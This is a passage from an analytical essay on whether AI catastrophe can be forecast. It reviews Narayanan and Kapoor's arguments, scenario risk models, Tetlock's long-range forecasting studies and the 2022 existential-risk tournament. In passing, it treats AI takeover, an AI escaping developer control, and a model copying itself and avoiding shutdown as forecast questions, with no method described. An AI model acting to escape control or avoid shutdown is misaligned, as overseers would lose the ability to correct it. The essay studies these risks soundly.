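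Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is that the logarithmic scoring rule penalizes underestimates of rare events far more heavily than overestimates. They infer that a forecaster who is unsure should report the high end of her range. For example, if she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.0001%, 0.01%, or 3%, her best report is the mean, about 1%, which is far above the middle value. But a government that wants to know the expected harm needs the mean, so reporting it is not a distortion. Her belief that the chance could well be 3% may be wrong, but a different scoring rule wouldn't correct that.

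Admitting ignorance can also make an estimate too high. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption within 50 years, because a lower number would seem overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

### Replacing numbers with words

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that without them governments would have to rely on words such as "serious" or "negligible", which are vaguer and harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that numbers are no clearer, because people interpret them differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. This bewildered experts, who would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times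 lower.

This story supports the defenders more than it supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how much her optimism differed from theirs. But it also shows that we can't tell from someone's estimate what they think the government should do about the risk.

Numbers can also help people find out where they disagree. Suppose Ann puts the chance of an AI takeover this century at 20% and Bob puts it at 0.1%. We can't wait to see who is right. But suppose Ann also gives a 60% chance that some AI system will escape its developers' control for at least a month by 2030, and Bob gives 2%. Such an escape is 30 times as likely on Ann's view as on Bob's, while the absence of one is about two and a half times as likely on Bob's view as on Ann's. Either result would be evidence about which of them understands AI better, though neither would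 settle whether there will be a takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use for forecasts of this kind, such as predictions of AI's performance on realistic tasks or its effects on jobs. They think someone who has predicted these well deserves more trust the next time, but that the questions have to be about something that matters. In 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by exam results, which they consider a poor guide even to whether AI will replace workers.

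A commenter on their essay raised a different problem. Governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and they can't learn that from a single probability of catastrophe. If a forecaster says 3% because she expects strict regulation, it would be a mistake to cite her figure as a reason not to regulate. For asteroids, we can estimate the risk on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such obvious starting point, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. The commenter concluded that the whole approach is useless, which seems too strong, since a forecaster can estimate the risk under each of two policies. But few of the estimates in the public debate are made this way, and Hubinger's 10% is not one of them.

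### Who has to justify their estimate?

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader asked how they can know that if nobody can estimate this risk reliably.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why they discuss only the reasons for thinking that estimates are too high. They say that people use high estimates to justify policies that restrict freedom, so those people bear the burden of evidence. If someone called for restrictions because of a low estimate, that estimate would deserve the same scrutiny. This is why they demand more from one side, but it doesn't support their own prediction about the effects of restrictions, which needs evidence as much as any other prediction.

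A burden of proof can be a rule about what to believe or about what to do. In a criminal trial, it is a rule about what to do. Jurors who acquit a man for lack of evidence may still think he is probably guilty. The rule exists because most people think punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.

Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is also about what to do. They hold that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If they are right, and nobody can justify an estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe to those who doubt it, then the government should not restrict AI because of that estimate. But it doesn't follow that the risk is below 10%, or that it is low, because a political principle is not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

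Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that those people can reasonably reject. This principle still allows a government to pay for research on AI safety, since this restricts nobody. It is less clear how the principle applies when one person's freedom puts others at risk. People who fear AI can say that the belief that AI is safe enough to build is controversial too, and that they reasonably reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government that leaves companies alone isn't forcing that belief on anyone. But governments already require a licence for a nuclear reactor before it has harmed anybody, and most people don't see this as a violation of liberal democracy. The dispute is then about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it acts.

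We can include the principle in a calculation by counting a wrongful restriction as worse than the practical losses it causes. If we triple the loss from restricting benign AI in the earlier example, the threshold for restricting AI rises from 5.7% to about 15%. We would still need some idea of whether the risk exceeds the new threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a number on how bad it is to violate a principle like this.

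*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the same argument about probabilities. It adds that the costs and benefits of policies are as uncertain as the risk, so nobody can be sure whether a restriction would do good or harm. It recommends policies that would help whatever the risk turns out to be.

The 2025 essay also calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A speculative risk in this sense is not necessarily small, and the obvious response is to investigate it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more research on the risks of AI. But unlike the astronomers, who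 knew which measurements they needed, AI researchers don't agree on what would answer their question.

Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. In 2026, the index of their essays, *at a glance*, still listed the one on probabilities as foundational.

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain more fully what they would require of a restriction. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but say a policy needs a stronger justification if it acts on harms that have not happened yet, burdens people who would not be directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They consider voluntary testing before a company releases a model a mild intervention and export controls on chips a modest one, but think that requiring a licence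 to release a model would need much more justification.

This standard is more practical than the one in the 2024 essay because it doesn't simply divide policies into those that restrict freedom and those that don't. But it also makes estimates relevant again, because if stronger measures need stronger justification, the size of the risk has to be part of that justification, even if a government describes it only roughly.

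### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who can't defend a single number may be able to defend a range. Philosophers and statisticians use the term "imprecise probabilities" for representing a belief by a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.1% to 20%. Unlike a single number, a range shows how little the forecaster knows. Friedman and Zeckhauser, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, argue that two forecasts with the same probability can call for different policies. If one forecaster says 5% and could defend anything from 4% to 6%, more research would probably not change what a government should do. If another says 5% but could defend anything from 0.01% to 40%, more research might be very valuable.

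When a range of probabilities includes the threshold between two policies, decision-makers need another rule to choose between them. They could act on the highest probability in the range, but this is a form of worst-case reasoning, and anyone could then change the policy by defending a slightly higher figure. They could act on the middle of the range, but then they would be relying on a single number again.

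The ends of a range need justification too. A forecaster who can't say why the risk is 5% may not be able to say why it is at least 0.1% or at most 20%. She could avoid the difficulty by choosing a range from 0% to 100%, but then no evidence could change it. Suppose new evidence is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The standard rule for updating probabilities turns a range from 0.1% to 20% into one from about 1% to 71%, but leaves a range from 0% to 100% unchanged.

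Ranges work best when people can rule out some probabilities. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates don't allow this, because some people in each group find the other group's numbers unreasonable. A range wide enough to include nearly all the estimates would include values on both sides of most thresholds a government might care about.

### Building an estimate from scenarios

Governments may need better estimates soon, because some laws already require estimates. Under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models should estimate the risks to society with "state of the art" methods, but the code doesn't define these. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found no agreement on which methods are best. The paper concentrates on people misusing AI for cyberattacks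 or weapons, and on some of the ways developers might lose control of it.

In the method of Malcolm Murray and colleagues, analysts choose a scenario, break it into steps, and estimate how AI changes each step. For example, suppose one type of criminal gang attempts 200 cyberattacks a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 300 and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $48 million, so AI adds $28 million. In practice, the analysts start from historical records and show experts how well AI models do on tests of hacking. The experts give ranges rather than single numbers, and a computer draws thousands of combinations of values from these ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

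The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others, with probabilities for each factor under each combination of its causes. It can include defenders as well as attackers, and it produces the probability that the damage will exceed some limit at which a regulator would demand an audit or a pause. But these networks can't easily represent feedback, such as defenders changing their methods after an attack. They also quickly become unmanageable, because a factor with ten causes, each either present or absent, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations.

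Breaking a scenario into steps makes the reasoning easier to check, but it can give a badly wrong answer if the steps depend on one another. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of a series of stages. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones go up.

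Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI system has a 30% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the attack has about a 0.2% chance of success. If a system that can do one step can do them all, the chance is 30%, more than a hundred times higher. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, although the abilities that AI systems need for different steps tend to improve together. Modelling these connections takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten for five steps to 45 for ten.

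Carpenter and colleagues propose adding up the results from the many scenarios their underwriters would assess. Multiplying a scenario's yearly frequency by its damage gives the expected loss per year. Suppose that, on average, one of the scenarios nobody has yet experienced would happen every 50 years and cause $50 billion in damage. Together, these scenarios would add $1 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who relies on past disasters and happens to think of only 30% of the new scenarios would miss $700 million of that.

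Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical case for the method allows for errors in underwriters' estimates, since these can't be compared with real catastrophes. But it depends on the assumption that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, which Narayanan and Kapoor would reject. If underwriters consistently exaggerate or underestimate the damage from AI, adding more scenarios won't correct the mistake.

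Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the models give similar estimates, those estimates deserve more confidence, and if they don't, the differences show which assumptions matter most. The models may also rank the same safety measure first even if they differ on the size of the risk, but that isn't enough to decide how much to spend. Suppose one model puts the damage from AI-assisted attacks at $10 billion a year and another puts it at $100 million, but in both of them better software updates would prevent 40% of the damage and staff training only 10%. A government with money for one measure should choose the updates whichever model is right. But if the updates cost $500 million a year, they are worth the money only if the first model is right, because they would prevent $4 billion of damage a year in that model and $40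 million in the other.

Models built from scenarios are also likely to miss some possible harms. Workshop participants thought many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover a small share of the ways things could go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the opposite bias in people's overall judgments. A low figure from such a model is not good evidence that AI is safe, though a high one may be a good reason to act.

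The hardest problem is checking whether a model is right. Engineers can check a flood risk model against records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. Researchers can ask volunteers to attempt one step of a cyberattack with and without AI, and measure how much the AI helps. They can also vary each assumption to see which ones change the result. Some analysts use language models in place of scarce human experts, which is cheaper but makes the estimates depend on the same kind of system whose risks the analysts are trying to measure.

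Testing parts of a model is much more practical for cyberattacks than for a takeover by a superintelligence. Even for cyberattacks, the records are incomplete and rarely show whether the attackers used AI. Loss of control has no historical cases, and there is no agreed list of the steps that would lead to it, so researchers don't yet know which parts to test.

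## How accurate are forecasts made ten or more years ahead?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of an AI catastrophe this century, but we can check many of the long-range forecasts that people have made about politics, technology and the economy in past decades. If these were no more accurate than guesses, that would support the claim that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. If some did well, we can ask what made their subjects predictable and whether AI is like them.

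### What Tetlock's earlier studies found

People often cite Expert Political Judgment, a project that Philip Tetlock began in the 1980s and described in a 2005 book. According to an essay in Cato Unbound, he recruited about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others whose work involved forecasting. Many readers took his results to mean that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, and that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile.

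Tetlock and colleagues reject both readings. The experts had trouble beating educated people from other fields and simple extrapolations of past rates, but they did better than chance. The book couldn't show that forecasts beyond five years are futile, because very few of them had reached their target dates.

The experts' accuracy fell slightly as they looked further ahead. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reported the scores in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). For forecasts one or two years ahead, the experts' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average and captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes. For longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, the figures were about 16 points and 13%. Tetlock himself had encouraged the gloomier reading by writing in 2015 that the experts'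 accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but their accuracy had not fallen all the way to chance.

Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project won the US intelligence tournaments and identified the superforecasters. Most of its questions ran for one to six months, but results from the few longer ones are mildly encouraging. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this fits with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but results over one year can't establish what happens over 25 years. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, adds that the results don't directly show whether events in AI are predictable.

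### Which countries would get the bomb?

Tetlock had also asked a few people to forecast 25 years ahead. The last of those forecasts came due in 2022, and he and his colleagues published the results in 2024.

Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them experts on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. In 1997 there were 34, including 11 proliferation experts and nine experts on borders and secession. Both groups estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders through secession, war or negotiation. They spent about a minute on each country.

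Over 25 years, the answer was yes for five of the 42 proliferation questions. India counted once, and Pakistan and North Korea counted twice each because both groups had considered them. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change. Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores with those of two mechanical rules. One always predicts no change, and the other gives every country the base rate. The second rule has an unfair advantage because nobody could have known the base rate in advance.

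| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
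| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three horizons, the proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. Experts did no better than the mechanical rules at five years, when almost nothing had happened, but did much better at 10 and 25 years. Experts were also selective in predicting proliferation. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

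Expertise didn't help with forecasts about borders. The experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Errors grew with the time horizon about 2.5 times faster than in forecasts about nuclear weapons. Both groups still beat the mechanical rules at 25 years.

### Why the bomb was easier to predict than borders

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that long-range forecasts work where the same causes regularly produce the same effects. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) find this persuasive in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to him and other commentators. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs certain materials and skills, and its leaders have to think the bomb is worth the sanctions. An expert can check these conditions country by country. Borders, however, change for many reasons, and hardly anyone knows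 enough about secession in Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Canada and Spain to judge them all.

Treisman also argued that expertise helps most when the regularities are too subtle for everyone to see but strong enough for experts to detect. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, makes a similar point about technical knowledge. Someone who follows Iran's nuclear programme in the newspapers will probably misjudge its progress, and the non-experts did tend to overestimate how easily countries could build a bomb. A newspaper reader is at less of a disadvantage in judging a border dispute.

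These explanations are plausible, but the commentators offered them after seeing the results. To test them, researchers would have to say in advance which subjects are regular enough for experts to forecast well. Tetlock and colleagues raise the possibility of a new tournament from 2024 to 2049, in which some forecasters would receive a checklist of the conditions for building a nuclear bomb. If the explanations are right, such checklists should improve forecasts about nuclear proliferation more than forecasts about borders.

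### How much rests on a few events

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. They had few forecasters and chose subjects that change slowly, to give people a fair chance of success. The forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought a chance was 3% had to put zero, and 65% of answers were zero. Many of these were easy to get right. In 1997, for example, it was obvious that Sweden was unlikely to test a nuclear weapon within five years. The experts kept their lead when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the harder cases, but there were very few of those.

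The successes were also not independent of one another. India and Pakistan tested within weeks of each other in 1998, so all five positive answers came from two episodes, one in South Asia and one in North Korea. Changing an outcome from yes to no adds 2*p* − 1 to the Brier score of a forecast *p*. If India had not tested, and Pakistan had then not tested at any point in the period, the experts' forecasts for Pakistan, which averaged 71%, would have scored about 0.42 worse. The non-experts' forecasts averaged 51% and would have scored only about 0.02 worse. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the experts' score at 25 years would have risen from 0.05 to about 0.08, level with the non-experts.

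The experts had good reasons to expect tests in South Asia, so their success wasn't necessarily just luck. When Tetlock and colleagues asked which outcomes might easily have gone the other way, the only candidate was an Iranian bomb. The experts had given Iran 52% and the non-experts 46%, so an Iranian bomb would have slightly increased the experts' lead. But the result could have largely disappeared if one government had decided differently, so it is weak evidence for general conclusions about foresight.

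Forecasts of nuclear war, which the 1997 group also made, show a more serious problem with judging people by their records. On average, the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the non-experts put it at 13%. No one used one, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. We can't tell from this outcome which group was closer to the true probability. Even if it was 13%, there was an 87% chance that no weapon would be used and the experts would score better.

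As long as there is no AI catastrophe, the people who gave it the lowest probability will have the best scores on that question, whether or not they understand the danger best. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions, but no scoring rule can make up for the lack of evidence when the event hasn't happened.

The 1997 forecasters also looked 50 and 100 years ahead, and the two groups nearly agreed at those ranges. Both put the chance of nuclear use by 2097 at about 40%, so trusting the experts more because of their record would hardly change our estimate for the century.

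Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend in the Brier scores to estimate how accurate the forecasts might be over longer periods. On this projection, after a little more than 50 years, forecasts about borders would be no better than answering 50% to every question, while the proliferation forecasts would still be better than that after 100 years. The 50% benchmark is easy to beat, because even someone who always predicts "no change" beats it as long as changes happen less than a quarter of the time.

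### Predictions about the year 2000

There are much larger collections of old forecasts, but when Muehlhauser looked for good evaluations of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, he concluded that it is hard to learn much from them.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to check. A 1964 report from the research organisation RAND predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that could only pass IQ tests. Other forecasts are precise enough to check. In 1980 a US government report predicted that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

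Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. We usually have no baseline either, such as a survey of what other people expected at the time or an extrapolation of existing trends, so we can't tell whether a correct forecast took any skill.

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers were among the best, and human hibernation lasting for months was among the worst. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) thinks Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90–95% of the list to come true. If they gave each item 92%, their Brier score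 was about 0.47, nearly twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

The list's forecasts were much more accurate on some subjects than others. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not explain why from their data. This is some evidence that progress in computing is easier to predict than progress in other fields. But predicting that businesses will use computers is much easier than predicting how this will affect employment, politics or war. People who say AI is unpredictable are mostly talking about effects like these.

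Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead. They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

Open Philanthropy paid for a follow-up on forecasts at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435. Success rates were between 33% and 37% for forecasts made ten years, 11 to 20 years, and more than 20 years ahead, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses.

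Even if longer-range forecasts succeed as often as shorter-range ones, they are less accurate in years. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time, so a ten-year forecast could be wrong by three years and still count, while a 30-year forecast could be wrong by nine.

Mullins also reports that 49% of forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded, but only 17% of those based on expert opinion. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND report, so the low rate may reflect that report rather than experts in general. Mullins concluded that every method beats a random guess, but the experts' 17% is below the 21% for guessing. The statistical test showed only that the experts weren't clearly worse than guessing.

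Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, found further problems. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%. Most people would call that a good forecast, but Mullins counted it as a failure because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

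### Evaluations since 2018

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, examined 1990s predictions about the weapons and equipment of 2020 and judged their accuracy "quite high". In a 2025 summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, they put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

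That is far above Mullins's success rates, but the two figures measure different things, and a high success rate isn't impressive if the forecasts were easy. Armed forces also help make such forecasts come true. A defence ministry that expects drones to matter in 25 years will probably spend money on them. The forecasts can still be useful, but some of their accuracy comes from planning, and nobody is planning to bring about an AI catastrophe.

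*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tested simple statistical models on ten economic variables, using long annual records from many countries. Some of the models were reasonably well calibrated at both 10 and 25 years, meaning that they gave about the right odds to a range of outcomes. This is compatible with Mullins's finding that the economy was the hardest subject to predict, with an 18% success rate, because Mullins checked single predictions. A model can be well calibrated because its ranges are wide. For variables that drift without returning to an average, the well-calibrated model was a random walk, whose ranges widen the further ahead it forecasts.

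Such a model is useful for judging how uncertain to be about an economy that keeps changing much as it has before. It can't show whether AI will make the economy behave differently, which is what the two sides of the bet on 15% growth disagree about.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

Some forecasts made ten or more years ahead beat guessing, so "long-range forecasting is impossible" is false if it means that none can. The 1980 population forecast was only about 4% too high after 20 years, and the proliferation experts did well 25 years ahead. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the further ahead people look, the more events could intervene, until their forecasts are more like opinion polls. This is a good objection to forecasts that depend on a long chain of events. But the proliferation experts didn't have to predict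 every election in Pakistan, because the reasons for wanting a bomb would probably outlast any one government.

A more careful sceptic could say that a few slow-moving subjects are predictable but most important ones are not. The evidence fits this view quite well, but we can't tell from it which group AI belongs to. Tetlock and colleagues complain that both sides can explain away almost any result. They want the two sides to agree on questions beforehand and state how much each possible result would change their minds.

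Although the proliferation study concerned a dangerous technology, its forecasters only had to predict which countries would acquire a weapon that others had possessed for more than 40 years. By 1988 they knew that the bomb worked and roughly what it took to build one. A closer parallel in AI would be predicting which countries will be able to train their own advanced models. Predicting what the first superintelligence would do is more like predicting in 1930 what nuclear weapons would do to world politics.

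Forecasts made when nuclear weapons were newer look less accurate. In 1963, 18 years after the first test, President Kennedy feared that there might be 25 nuclear powers before long. Sixty years later there were nine. His warning may have helped keep the number down, since governments later negotiated a treaty against proliferation. Experts in 1988 had decades of evidence about which countries tried to get the bomb and which gave up, but nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

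Many forecasts about AI are also conditional, and we can score these only if the condition is met. Poast gives the example of the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to its violent past, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so the prediction can't be scored, though people often call it a failure. Similarly, if governments ban superintelligence and people survive, Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of extinction will be neither right nor wrong.

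Some questions about advanced AI resemble those on which experts did well. Factories for the most advanced chips take years to build and depend on a few suppliers, so a specialist might be able to predict which countries will have them in ten years. That forecast would be useful to a government planning export controls, and people could check it. It would be much less useful for estimating the chance that an AI system escapes human control, because that also depends on how the system behaves.

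## How well have forecasters predicted AI so far?

People have been making checkable forecasts about AI for decades, but large forecasting tournaments and expert panels on the subject are only a few years old. Hundreds of experts and superforecasters have taken part in them, and enough of their forecasts have been settled to show some patterns. Most of the settled forecasts were about test scores, company revenue, and when AI would be able to do particular things, and none were about a takeover by a superintelligence. To use them as evidence about existential risk, we need to know whether people who predict such things well also judge the larger risk well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was partly an attempt to find out.

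### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers. They discussed their forecasts in teams, and each team summarised its members' arguments. The organisers rewarded people for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. In a summary of the results, Hadshar gives these medians for AI:

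| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left (counted as extinction) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left (counted as extinction) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

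The experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this gap as a reason against using such numbers in policy. Different views on when advanced AI will arrive explained only a small part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

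The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The experts were not a representative sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Only about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk, so a different 30 people could have given a quite different median.

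### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. The method, proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), divides skilled forecasters into two independent groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If you expect the other group to work hard and get near the truth, a good way to predict their answer is to try to find the true answer yourself.

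In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy answer is zero, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. All three could win by writing zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that one member of the group always does the modelling, and everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same number, they have to do the modelling too to win.

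A forecaster might also leave out something she knows because she doubts that the other group knows it. Karger and colleagues address this by using large groups whose members share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

In an experiment on questions with checkable answers, people assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people assigned to an ordinary scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than people who expected no score. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but weaker evidence about AI forecasts, where careful people reach very different answers. If Bob is scored on predicting Anna's estimate of extinction risk, and she trusts arguments that he rejects, he can't find her estimate by researching the risk himself. He would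 do better to find out what people like Anna usually think.

In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted the median forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. Their reciprocal scores measured how well they predicted those medians. Participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried about AI. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%.

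This would favour the lower estimates if forecasters with good reciprocal scores were also more accurate about the distant future, but nobody knows whether they are. Hadshar also notes that the two groups were equally good at predicting experts, and that superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may already know one another's views.

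### Why few people changed their minds

Neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, even though participants could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

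Some participants gave more ordinary explanations. They communicated mostly through written comments to teammates they knew only by username. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, who also had video calls. Half were experts worried about AI and half were sceptics, mainly superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. That fall owed little to the sceptics' arguments. Six worried participants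 lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar organization would find a model with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that, on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

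The two groups gave similar answers to some questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people's thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction and a large fall in population or well-being. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, while the sceptics expected this by about 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

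### The first 38 results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
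| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would make this set of outcomes about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. But a general improvement in language models raises all four scores, and someone who underestimated that improvement would get all four wrong, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

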